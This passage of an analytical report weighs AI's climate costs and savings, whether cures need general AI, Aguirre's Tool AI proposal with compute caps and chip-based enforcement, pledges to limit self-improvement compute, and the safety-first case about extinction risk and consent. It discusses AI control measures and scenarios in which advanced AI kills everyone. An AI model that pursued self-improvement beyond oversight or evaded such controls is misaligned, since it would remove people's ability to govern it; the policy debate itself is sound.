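The figure for electricity assumes that AI could raise the output of wind and solar farms by up to 20%. Software can't increase the amount of sunlight, so much of the gain has to come from wasting less power. For all of a 20% gain to come from this, a farm would have to be wasting a sixth of its potential output today. Farms on overloaded grids may waste that much, but a farm that already sells nearly everything it generates has little to gain.

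Most of the researchers work for Systemiq, a consultancy that holds the underlying data and has not published them. Their estimate leaves out rebound effects. It also doesn't confirm the IEA's estimate of 1.4 billion tonnes, which covers buildings, industry and transport, because the two overlap mainly in cars.

Stern and colleagues wrote partly in response to weaker studies that AI companies had helped to produce. The best-known example is Google's claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030. Ketan Joshi, a climate and energy analyst, recounts in *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026) that he traced the figure to a 2021 blog post by the Boston Consulting Group, which had extrapolated it from its "experience with clients". Google was still using the figure in April 2025 in policy advice to the European Union.

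### What data centres use

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, a little over 1.5% of the world's total and 17% more than in 2024. Those that specialise in AI used 50% more than in 2024. Data centres would rank 11th among countries in electricity use, between France and Saudi Arabia, according to a UN report covered by the German broadcaster DW.

The figures for data centres' electricity use are better founded than the projected savings, but they are also estimates. Public data on the industry are patchy, so the IEA calculates consumption from the number of servers that manufacturers ship and how much power they draw. Its central forecast for 2030 is about 950 terawatt-hours, or 3% of the world's electricity, with AI-focused centres using nearly half. Chip shortages and slow grid connections make a much higher figure unlikely before 2030. After that, the agency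 thinks demand could exceed its forecast.

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and Google says its typical text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in 2025. Spencer and Singh calculate that if AI text answers replaced every internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Total demand is still rising because people use AI more, and for tasks that need more energy. Making a video or having an AI agent carry out a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short written answer.

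Generating electricity for data centres emits about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That is 0.5% of global emissions from burning fuel, excluding data centres' backup generators and chip manufacturing. The IEA expects about 350 million tonnes in 2035. Much of data centres' emissions comes from video streaming, file storage and other services that have little to do with AI. Joshi quotes an estimate by the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao that AI caused between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes in 2025, which is at most 0.14% of global greenhouse gas emissions.

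### What the technology companies report

Companies divide their emissions into three groups. Scope 1 is what they emit directly, for instance from backup generators. Scope 2 comes from generating the electricity they buy, and scope 3 from everything else connected with the business, such as making its chips and the concrete for its buildings.

Companies can count scope 2 emissions in two ways. Suppose a data centre uses 100 million kilowatt-hours from a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The location-based method uses the grid's average and gives 40,000 tonnes. If the company has also signed contracts for 90 million kilowatt-hours of wind power, the market-based method counts that electricity as emission-free and gives 4,000 tonnes, although the data centre still draws the same mixture of power from the grid.

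Google's parent company, Alphabet, lists scope 2 emissions for 2025 of 15.1 million tonnes under the location-based method, more than five times the 2.8 million tonnes it lists under the market-based method.

Neither figure measures exactly how Google's electricity use affects the climate. If a contract pays for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built, it reduces emissions, but the location-based figure does not deduct that reduction from the buyer's emissions. A company can also buy certificates from a wind farm that has been running for years, which may lower only its reported emissions. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, so they have probably paid for a good deal of new capacity.

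Google's emissions from its own operations and electricity fell by 2% in 2025 while its electricity use rose by 37%, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”*. The fall depends on market-based accounting. Total emissions rose by 18%, the largest annual increase Google has reported, mainly because of manufacturing AI hardware (Axios, *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring*, 2026). Google aims to halve its emissions from 2019 levels by 2030, but they have risen by more than 80% so far, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*.

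The other large companies have different targets, and they measure progress after making different adjustments. Joshi sets them out as follows.

| Company | Target | Adjustments to the headline figure |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Halve emissions from 2019 to 2030 | Clean-power contracts; leaves out some of scope 3 |
| Microsoft | Cut emissions by more than half from 2020 to 2030, and remove more carbon than it emits | Clean-power contracts and certificates; leaves out some of scope 3 |
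| Amazon | Net-zero emissions by 2040 | Clean-power contracts and certificates |
| Meta | Cut scopes 1 and 2 by 42% from 2021 to 2031 | Clean-power contracts and certificates |

Meta's main target excludes scope 3, the category in which Google's emissions grew. Joshi compiled the four companies' figures and found that most were moving away from their targets even after the adjustments. Google, Microsoft and Meta have named AI as a cause of their growing energy use, but none of the companies says how much of the growth it accounts for.

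Google also says, in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, that efficient hardware, better software and clean power avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, and that its footprint would otherwise have been five times as large. This estimate compares Google's emissions with those of a hypothetical company that grew just as fast without those measures. It may be a fair description of Google's efforts, but the company's emissions still went up.

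Google also says that nine of its products helped others save 41 million tonnes in 2025. One is Solar API, which uses AI to estimate how much power a roof could produce. In the previous year's report, Google credited it with helping partners save 6 million tonnes. Joshi found in the footnotes that this figure included all the savings from solar panels whose installers had used the tool. Many of those roofs would have got panels without it, so Google would have to subtract their savings to measure the tool's own effect.

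### The audit of climate claims

Joshi's report is the most systematic check so far of claims by the industry and its supporters about AI and the climate. In September and October 2025 he reviewed eight sources and found 154 claims that some use of AI reduces emissions. The sources were two chapters of the IEA's *Energy and AI*, the paper by Stern and colleagues, Google's sustainability report and four publications from Microsoft or its staff. For each claim, he recorded the type of AI and the best evidence cited.

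Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research. Another 29% cited company publications, 8% cited other sources such as news outlets and campaign groups, and 36% cited nothing. Even the IEA's report had some poor citations. A claim that AI had cut a cruise line's fuel use by 5% came from a website with no named authors, and a claim that AI could avoid half of construction material waste came from the site of a company that sells cost estimates.

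Almost all the claims (150, or 97%) concerned what Joshi calls traditional AI, which is close to what this report calls narrow AI. Four concerned consumer chatbots and similar tools, and all four came from a 2023 Microsoft document. Joshi found no example of a chatbot leading to a large, verifiable cut in emissions. He argues that companies use the word "AI" for both kinds of program so that the benefits of small, specialised ones seem to excuse the pollution from large, general ones.

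The definitions make the split look somewhat cleaner than it is. Joshi counted a language model as traditional if its builders had trained it for a narrow purpose, such as answering questions about climate reports. He also counted 17 claims as traditional when the type of AI was unclear, although he was satisfied that none involved a consumer chatbot. Even if all 17 had been about chatbots, 86% of the claims would still have concerned narrow tools.

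The audit found that 74% of the claims didn't cite a published paper. Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026), one of the environmental groups that commissioned it, announced that these claims were unproven, but whether a claim cites a paper doesn't settle whether it is true. Joshi also didn't test the mathematical models behind the large estimates, and he sometimes claims more than his evidence supports. For example, Stern and colleagues said that AI could bring three sectors 36% closer to an ambitious path for cutting emissions, but Joshi presents this as a 36% cut in global emissions.

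The audit gives good reason to distrust the lists of examples in company reports. It provides little evidence about AGI, because it covers claims about AI that already exists or is close to existing.

### Savings and emissions in 2035

The IEA estimates that AI could save 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, while data centres would emit about 350 million. AI would therefore reduce emissions overall if the world achieved more than a quarter of those savings. If data centres grow much faster and emit 500 million tonnes, the world would need to achieve more than about 36%.

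But the emissions forecast has a firmer basis than the savings estimate. The IEA's forecast of 350 million tonnes starts from electricity that data centres already use and servers that factories are already building. The estimate of 1,400 million tonnes is what AI would save if many companies and governments overcame obstacles that they are not yet overcoming. Nobody has measured how much AI saves worldwide today, so this estimate has no equivalent starting point.

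The comparison also combines different kinds of AI. Joshi cites scenarios from the equipment maker Schneider Electric in which generative AI, the kind behind chatbots and image generators, uses 6 to 14 times as much energy in 2030 as traditional AI. If that ratio still holds in 2035 and AI causes half of data centres' emissions, or 175 million tonnes, traditional AI's narrow tools would emit only about 12 to 25 million tonnes. They would also provide nearly all of the 1,400 million tonnes of savings, which come mostly from programs that run boilers, plan routes and control factories. Generative AI would emit the other 150 million tonnes or more without comparable savings.

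Supporters of general AI can object that this treats general and specialised AI as more separate than they are. Spencer and Singh confirm that specialised scientific models need a tiny fraction of the computing that the largest models do, but add that ideas pass between the two. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, has improved predictions of how new materials behave, and engineers increasingly use language models in their work. If general systems make it much easier to write and install narrow tools, some of the savings from those tools should be credited to them, but nobody has yet estimated how much.

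### The bet on AI

Some people in the industry accept that AI will add to emissions but think it should grow anyway. In the best-known version of this view, Eric Schmidt prefers betting on AI to constraining it. They argue that governments will miss their climate targets whatever happens to AI, so restraint would give up a possible solution and gain very little.

Data centres cause about 0.3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. If they emitted 350 million tonnes a year for ten years, the total would be 3.5 billion tonnes. That would warm the planet by about 0.001°C, under the UN's rule that five years of the world's emissions add 0.1°C. Anyone who thinks AI has even a small chance of transforming energy could reasonably accept that much warming.

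Betting on AI would lead to far more warming if people put off other emissions cuts while they wait for it. Warming depends on all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so later cuts can't simply make up for the delay. Ten more years of emissions at the present rate would add about 0.2°C, or 200 times as much as the data centres.

If the world cut its emissions steadily to zero over 25 years, starting now, it would emit as much in total as it does in 12.5 years at today's rate. If it instead waited ten years for AI and kept emitting at today's rate, it would have only 2.5 years' worth of that total left. To stay within it, the world would then have to cut emissions steadily to zero in five years, so AI would have to make the transition five times as fast. New energy technologies have usually taken about 20 years to get from the first product to the mass market.

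A defender could answer that advanced AI might find a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. That would let the world undo some of the warming, but only by removing and storing hundreds of billions of tonnes. It couldn't bring back people who had died in heatwaves or species that had gone extinct in the meantime.

Building AI doesn't require postponing other emissions cuts, and Stern and colleagues want governments to pursue both, by steering AI towards grids, food and transport instead of leaving its uses to the market. But some cuts are being postponed. Joshi reports that American electricity companies have cited demand from data centres as a reason to keep coal plants open longer, and that Australia's climate advisers recommended weaker targets for 2035 partly because of that demand. Spencer and Singh expect data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of their own gas-fired power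 by 2030, mostly in the United States. Those generators could run for decades.

Two IEA analysts, writing for the Italian energy site RiEnergia, think people overstate both the risk that AI will greatly worsen climate change and the chance that it will solve the problem alone. The savings they estimate, around 5%, would be far less than the world needs to meet its climate goals.

Based on cumulative emissions, each year's delay to AGI would add about 0.02°C of warming if AGI would end all emissions on arrival. If AGI would save only as much as the IEA thinks today's AI could, a year's delay would add about 0.0005°C, or about 0.002°C using Stern's highest estimate. Even these smaller figures assume that delaying AGI would delay the savings, but most of the tools in both estimates are narrow ones that companies could install without AGI.

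## Whether the benefits need general AI

Narrow AI already reads mammograms, predicts protein shapes and saves energy, so some of the benefits don't need AGI. Supporters of the substitution reply say people could get nearly all of them without it. They disagree about what should take AGI's place. Some want narrow tools and better-funded biology, while others would also allow very capable general AI as long as it does not act on its own.

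### Aguirre's tools

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, sets out the fullest proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks AGI is dangerous because it would combine autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (working across many fields) and high intelligence. He would bar AI that combines all three at or above the level of the best humans, at least until developers can show that they control it. He wants "Tool AI" instead, in which at least one of the three is missing or strictly limited. The table applies his rules to five kinds of system.

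| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-shape predictor | No | No | Yes | Ordinary liability |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes | Present regulation, no extra liability |
| Simple personal assistant | Yes | Yes | No | Ordinary liability |
| "Oracle" that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes | Ordinary liability |
| AI scientist running its own research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict liability, and a ban unless proved controllable |

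The AI scientist in the last row is roughly the virtual biologist Amodei hopes for. Under strict liability, its developer would pay for any harm it caused, even after taking every reasonable precaution, and executives could be personally liable.

Aguirre would also limit computing power to prevent superintelligence. No model could use more than 10^27 operations in total for training, or more than 10^20 a second when running. About 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can run at the second limit, and at that speed they would reach the first in about four months. Governments could enforce both limits through the chips, because only a few companies make them, and those companies can build in locks that require a licence. Inspectors could check where a chip is by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres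 away.

The limits would leave most scientific tools alone. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4.

He argues that Tool AI could provide "(almost) everything" people want, because medicine already has plenty of talented biologists and chemists, who need better tools more than they need replacements. He admits cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He says that if the tools aren't enough, people can still build AGI once it is safe, and almost everyone will get the rewards then.

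Whether "almost everyone" is right depends on how long the wait is. At 62 million deaths a year, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait, or one in thirteen of those alive today. Most of today's adults would die during a fifty-year wait.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 Aguirre's institute published a much shorter demand, the Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg covered that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people have signed, according to the Center for AI Safety. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve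 Bannon.

This ban would cover less than Aguirre's because it applies only to AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. A company could still run a million copies of a system as good as a skilled biologist. Much of the extra labour that the benefits argument relies on would therefore stay legal, although somebody would have to stop the copies from designing a superintelligence.

The signatories disagree about whether a ban would give up any benefits. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who both call superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and want controllable tools instead. Bengio says advances at the frontier "could unlock solutions to major global challenges" and wants scientists to work out how to move towards superintelligence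 safely. Harari and Moore's position depends on the substitution reply being true, whereas Bengio could support the ban even if some cures were possible only with superintelligence.

### Javorsky's programme

Emilia Javorsky's alternative is mainly a plan for medicine. She sets it out in *The Roadmap Forward*, which accompanies her essay on cancer. She would scale up the AI tools that companies and universities already have, put more money into promising areas of cancer research, and remove ten obstacles to medical progress, most of which involve data, money or institutions.

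Many of her proposals involve little or no AI. She wants less smoking, wider vaccination against hepatitis B, and a non-profit body to take promising but unprofitable drugs through approval. The price of CAR-T treatment, which now uses each patient's own immune cells, might fall from $500,000 to between $10,000 and $20,000 if manufacturers could use donors' cells. She also wants a national collection that links cancer patients' genes, scans, treatments and outcomes. Her model for gathering data on a large scale is the UK Biobank, which follows 500,000 people over more than 20 years.

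Someone who wants AGI could support nearly all of this, since a general AI would need the same data. The two plans conflict only if they compete for resources, and Javorsky believes they do. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), she said that capital is finite and that investors put too much of it into computing and too little into measuring biology.

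### Whether the money would move

Javorsky illustrates the imbalance by comparing the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion she expects private investors to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. The institute's budget is 1.3% of that sum. Her figure for the institute matches the $7,224 million that the *NCI Fiscal Year 2026 Professional Judgment Budget Proposal* lists for 2024.

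But she is comparing one public agency with a whole industry, whose data centres also do a lot of work unrelated to superintelligence. Her cancer figure leaves out spending by drug companies, charities and other governments. According to Transformer, AI for the life sciences alone attracted more than $70 billion between 2020 and 2024. That is about $14 billion a year, twice the institute's budget, though only part of it went to cancer.

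The comparison also doesn't show that AI is taking money from medicine. Javorsky writes that biotech's share of funding is at a 20-year low, but its share would fall whenever AI companies raised more, even if biotech companies raised as much as before. She gives better evidence on the Center for Humane Technology podcast, where she says that venture funding for new biotech ideas is at a ten-year low. Still, investors may have pulled back for other reasons, such as the long wait for a return.

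If governments banned AGI tomorrow, investors would look for the next most profitable use of their money, which might be smaller AI models or something unrelated to health. Congress sets the National Cancer Institute's budget. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting that budget by more than 37%, or about $2.7 billion, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *On the cusp of dramatic advances in cancer treatments* (2025). The next year the White House proposed a slight increase for the institute but a cut for its parent agency, as the AACR's *Cancer Policy Monitor* (2026) reported. Robert Kennedy, the health secretary, defended the cut by citing the deficit and other priorities.

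If private spending reached $540 billion, a 1.3% tax on it would raise enough to double the institute's budget, and nobody would have to stop building AGI. Javorsky's comparison is therefore a better argument for funding cancer research than for banning AGI.

### What general systems might add

General models have already made discoveries in mathematics that specialised programs had not. Joel Thayer, a policy adviser at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, writes in a November 2026 column for Townhall that unreleased systems from OpenAI and Anthropic have resolved hundreds of open problems. He includes the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. The two companies' models also write software and answer everyday questions, so they are general in the ordinary sense.

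Javorsky accepts that AI can greatly speed up mathematics and physics, but thinks biology is different because it lacks known rules. Another difference is that a computer can check a proof, while a drug has to go through trials. The discoveries in mathematics are good evidence that a general AI can have ideas that experts missed for decades, but much weaker evidence that its ideas about cancer would be right.

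Examples from biology and materials research are harder to classify. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg writes that Meta researchers are generating new crystal structures suited to augmented-reality glasses, but he doesn't say in that passage whether a general model proposed them. He also mentions models of cells and proteins from Biohub, the research organisation he started with his wife, Priscilla Chan. These models help scientists design drugs, but they are specific to biology and so support the case for specialised tools.

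Supporters of general AI have a stronger argument when data is scarce. A specialised model usually learns from many examples of a single problem, but a rare cancer may have only a few hundred patients. A general model could also draw on what it has learned about other cancers, chemistry and doctors' case reports. It might also combine knowledge from different fields. The melanoma vaccine from Moderna and Merck needed gene sequencing, immunology and decades of work on mRNA, and few people are expert in all three.

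Aguirre's partial answer is that developers could spend half of a limited computing budget on general training and half on a narrower range of tasks. He expects this to produce superhuman skill at those tasks, backed by general intelligence close to a human's. But neither kind of model can learn from measurements nobody has taken, so Javorsky's data collection would still be necessary.

### How much longer cures would take

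The earlier example of a drug that takes ten years to develop, four for thinking and design and six for trials, gives a rough idea of what people would lose by relying on tools instead of AGI. If tools made the first stage ten times as fast, the drug would arrive after 6.4 years. An AGI that made it 100 times as fast would save only about four more months, so Aguirre's "almost" is fair on these figures.

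The loss could be much larger if AGI also chose better drugs. Suppose that developers test one drug at a time and that one in ten now succeeds. The average wait for a success would be 30 years if tools raised this rate to one in five, and 12 years if AGI raised it to one in two. Slow trials therefore support the substitution reply only if general AI would not understand disease much better than scientists with good tools, which nobody has tested so far.

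The climate case for AGI is even weaker. Narrow tools account for nearly all the estimated emissions savings from AI, and chemists using specialised programs might also be the first to find a breakthrough such as emission-free cement.

### Redirecting computing power

Rather than a ban or a halt, Thayer wants Trump to get the leading developers to commit at least 75% of their computing power to serving businesses, researchers and ordinary Americans. Most of it now goes towards recursive self-improvement, he says, in which AI systems build their own successors. Outside evaluators, whom the companies have already agreed to admit, would check compliance.

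He cites an estimate that developers now use less than 40% of their computing power to run models for practical purposes. Raising that from 40% to 75% would nearly double the computing power serving users and cut the share left for everything else from 60% to 25%. But this limits only the share, so once a company had 2.4 times as much computing power in total, the remaining 25% would be as large as today's 60%. If their electricity use grew by 50% a year, as it did for AI data centres in 2025, companies would reach that total in a little over two years, or sooner with more efficient chips.

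Mark Zuckerberg's pledge has the same weakness. In September 2026 he wrote that committing "the significant majority of compute towards serving people" was one of the best ways to develop AI safely, according to Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. He gave no percentage. According to the newsletter Sources, he expects every competitive developer to spend heavily on self-improvement or fall behind. He proposes building enough capacity for Meta and others to keep pace while still using most of their computers for people's own goals. The pledge therefore does not require Meta to slow down.

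"Serving people" also doesn't have to mean treating disease. Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter, and PPC Land points out that Zuckerberg's essay never uses the word "advertising". A company could keep either promise by selling more advertisements or making better video games. To help cancer patients, a pledge would have to specify how much computing goes to medical research and who can use it.

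### The Genesis Mission

Thayer wants the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, to cure cancer before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Trump launched the programme by executive order in November 2025, with the Department of Energy in charge. By July 2026 it had 20 agencies, 33 research challenges and more than $5 billion in commitments, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

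Cancer is only a small part of the Genesis Mission. Its first projects are for energy, basic science and national security, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). It also has a medical branch, the Bio Genesis Mission. In the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health says patients with cancer "cannot afford to wait decades" for discoveries. In an earlier $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD, the Energy Department planned two supercomputers for work on fusion, defence and cancer. Roytburg (2025) quotes the scientist Trey Ideker, who expected AI and big data to make "a massive dent in cancer" within eight years but said AI alone would not solve it.

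Thayer's deadline is about 26 months away. At the median pace of clinical development, a drug that entered trials when he wrote would reach patients in 2035. He says the bottleneck in biomedical discovery "may be computation rather than ideas", but offers no evidence, and faster computers wouldn't shorten the trials in any case.

One part of the programme closely resembles what Javorsky wants. The National Science Foundation is putting $100 million, about 2% of the $5 billion, into datasets modelled on the Protein Data Bank, the collection that made AlphaFold possible. The programme has also raised her worry about competition for money. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the programme, has had to dispute reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

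The Genesis Mission isn't a clear alternative to general AI, though. Its partners include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that Gil wants AI agents to handle the whole scientific process, including forming hypotheses, designing experiments, running simulations and analysing the results. Aguirre might accept such a system as a tool if scientists approve the important steps, but without their approval it starts to look like the AI scientist he would ban.

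### Where to draw the line

An AI that could cure cancer unaided would be general, even if it were called narrow. It would have to read the literature, form hypotheses, design drugs, run laboratories, plan trials, satisfy regulators and organise manufacturing, and most of those skills would carry over to other fields. Aguirre makes a milder version of this point about self-driving cars, noting that driving is a single task but takes broad knowledge of the world to do reliably.

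The AI does not have to work alone. Aguirre suggests combining several AI systems with ordinary software, in ways that people can follow and control. For example, one system might propose drug targets, a second design molecules and a third predict which would be toxic, with scientists deciding what to test. Their reviews would add a few weeks, which matters little when the clinical trials take six years.

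Banning general AI and allowing narrow AI would be too crude. A narrow system with expert knowledge of viruses could help someone design a dangerous virus, and Aguirre would regulate such a system more strictly than other narrow tools. A general model that can only answer questions might be safer than that system.

Computing power is easier to measure than generality, and a limit based on it would spare most specialised tools. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, makes a related point: slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would not stop progress on protein models or self-driving cars, which have little to do with language models. (He also thinks superintelligence is many innovations away, which is harder to believe after the mathematical results of 2026.)

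However, a fixed limit on computing would weaken over time. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. If the same were true of the largest models, after five years developers could do with 10^27 operations what once took about 10^29. Regulators would have to lower the limit almost a hundredfold in that time to keep it equally strict.

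Limits on autonomy are more closely related to the danger, but harder to enforce. Aguirre concedes that it may be difficult to build a very capable general model that nobody can easily turn into an agent. Regulators would therefore have to monitor how people use a model as well as test it.

For cancer research, a reasonable compromise would be to let general models propose ideas, require people to approve the experiments, and keep the models from designing their successors. Curing cancer doesn't obviously require an AI to improve itself. Developers could object that a better model would have better ideas about cancer. They may be right, and if so, the compromise would delay some cures.

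The Statement on Superintelligence would permit even a superintelligent cancer researcher once scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public accepted it. This test doesn't depend on whether a cancer-curing AI counts as narrow, but someone still has to decide how much evidence of safety is enough.

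## The case that survival comes first

The worse extinction would be than a late cure, the more evidence of safety people should demand. Supporters of the safety-first argument think extinction would be far worse. They argue that dead people can't use a cure, that extinction is permanent, and that most of the people who would face the danger haven't agreed to it.

### A cure needs living patients

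Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the argument that AGI would save the sick by saying it would kill them along with everyone else. Bengio makes the point more mildly in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He imagines medical breakthroughs that quickly double life expectancy. If people can get them only by risking everyone's death, he writes, "the accelerationist bet is not worth much", and it may be better to "find the cure for cancer a bit later". He also includes the loss of freedom and democracy among the risks, but these differ from extinction because people living under a dictatorship could still benefit from a cure.

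A cure needs living patients, but that fact alone doesn't show how large a risk of extinction is too large. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise cures cancer. The expected value of the cure is then a tenth lower than it would be if AGI were safe, and nobody would turn down a cure for that reason. The gamble is frightening because it could kill 8.3 billion people, which would be just as bad if AGI offered no cures.

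Yudkowsky and Soares can ignore this gap because they think catastrophe is nearly certain, but anyone who thinks the risk is lower has to say how much risk is acceptable.

Nobody can follow a rule that forbids every risk of extinction, however small. Häggström (2025), a Swedish mathematician, notes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. Häggström thinks the AI companies are acting immorally, but he would not object to a new model with a 1 in 10^30 chance of ending civilisation. Bengio also stops short of demanding zero risk and wants the chance to be "infinitesimal".

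Bostrom objects that caution, too, can only delay people's deaths. Whether this answers the argument depends on whether humanity's survival matters beyond the survival of each person. Few people would consider a woman's death from cancer at 80 equal to her death on the same day as all her children and grandchildren, though she loses one life in both cases.

In *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation counts only people who exist now, and mostly their own well-being. It therefore leaves out preferences such as Häggström's concern for future generations. Häggström also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no poll on that trade, and someone with a year to live might answer differently from someone in good health.

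### Late cures and permanent extinction

People can correct the mistake of being too careful with AGI, but not the mistake of being too hasty. If AGI arrives ten years late and cures cancer, everyone alive at that point can benefit, but if it kills everyone, no later discovery can help.

People usually learn to handle dangerous technology by trial and error. Thalidomide, a drug that doctors gave for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, and governments then tightened the rules for testing drugs. People couldn't learn from an extinction this way, because nobody would be left to change the rules. This argument is stronger than the one about living patients, because it explains why even a modest risk of extinction might deserve special treatment.

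Waiting has this advantage only if safety research progresses in the meantime. Otherwise people would face the same gamble after the delay.

Delay is also irreversible for anyone who dies during it. A cure that arrives ten years late is no use to an 85-year-old with heart failure. A defender of delay can answer that delay would be final for some people, whereas extinction would be final for all 8.3 billion and would rule out every later generation. That is a good answer, but it relies on extinction being the larger of two permanent losses, so the defender can no longer claim that only one of the choices does permanent harm.

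Some accelerationists argue that human extinction by AI would be less final than it sounds, because the AIs could build their own civilisation. If so, AI would differ from an asteroid, which might leave no intelligent life at all. For anyone who would value the lives of such AIs as much as human ones, this weakens the argument that extinction is bad because it prevents future generations, but it doesn't make the deaths of the people alive at the time any less bad.

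A pause could also become permanent. *Debating Superintelligence*, published by the debate-teaching site DebateUS, raises this objection to the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban until there is enough evidence of safety and enough public support. Opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops has lasted for decades despite broad scientific agreement that they are safe, and people find superintelligence far more frightening. Nobody could show beyond dispute that either condition had been met, so the ban would stay in place by default.

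The history of nuclear power partly supports this worry. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase it out, and parliament abandoned the plan in 2010. Voters and politicians can reverse a ban, unlike an extinction, but this reversal took thirty years. If AGI could have ended all deaths, about 1.9 billion people would die during a delay that long. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of such a delay by writing an expiry date into the ban, so that its supporters would have to win the argument again every few years. But an expiry date would also make it easier for a badly informed parliament to let the ban lapse.

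### Who has agreed to the risk

Häggström asks readers to imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A drawbridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to refuse. He was writing in August 2025 about whether Sam Altman should release GPT-5, but the example applies equally to later models.

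Häggström thinks three differences from the driver's case each strengthen Altman's duty of restraint. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, the stakes are vastly greater, and the driver at least asks his passengers.

The taxi is a convenient example for him because five minutes hardly matter. In an ambulance carrying a dying patient, a 1% risk might be well worth taking, which is close to Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery. But even if a gamble is wise, it doesn't follow that somebody may take it on other people's behalf. A decent crew would still ask the patient if they could, as well as the relatives riding along, who aren't ill and could die in the crash.

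Consent is much harder to define for eight billion people than for one patient, who can refuse treatment. If everyone on earth could refuse AGI, one objector could stop it, and the same rule would have stopped most large engineering projects in history. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström accepts that the medical idea doesn't fit and asks instead for democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

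In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström made this more demanding, asking for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". No institution could hold such a vote, and about a quarter of the population is under 15. A vote would not protect minorities either. If 60% of people voted to wait, the sick among the other 40% would have to wait too.

The main objection is that refusing AGI also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to them, such as cancer patients who would die waiting for a cure. One reply is that killing is worse than letting die. A company whose AI kills people has harmed them, while a government that delays a cure has not given anyone cancer. But a ban stops others from helping, which is more like blocking an ambulance than failing to call one. A defender of the ban can answer that police are justified in blocking an ambulance that is about to drive into a crowd.

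Governments already restrict some research on these grounds. A reader discussing *The costs of caution* mentioned gain-of-function experiments, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. These experiments might speed up vaccine research, but many countries limit them because an accident could kill people who had no say in the matter.

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker thinks people who object to imposing risk on others are inconsistent, because they drive to work though they might run somebody over, and talk to people though they might pass on the flu. He concludes that risking other people's lives can't settle the question by itself, so the argument becomes about numbers.

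He is right about that, but AGI would be far riskier than driving if the warnings are even roughly correct. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, so the average person's yearly risk of dying in one is around 0.014%. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year, some 70 times as high. Drivers also get the same freedom they allow others, and voters can change the traffic laws. People who will never own shares in an AI company would face the danger of AGI without a comparable say.

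### Emma Pierson's choice

People who argue about who may impose a delay on the sick are usually well themselves. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, is an exception. She explained her position in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic on 21 June 2026.

Pierson learned at 20 that she carried a mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Around that time, she met Dario Amodei at Stanford, a researcher who was working on early screening and shared her hope of using AI to detect cancer. He advised her on how to enter the field, prepared her for the scholarship that paid for her doctorate, and warned her off screening companies that exaggerated what they could do.

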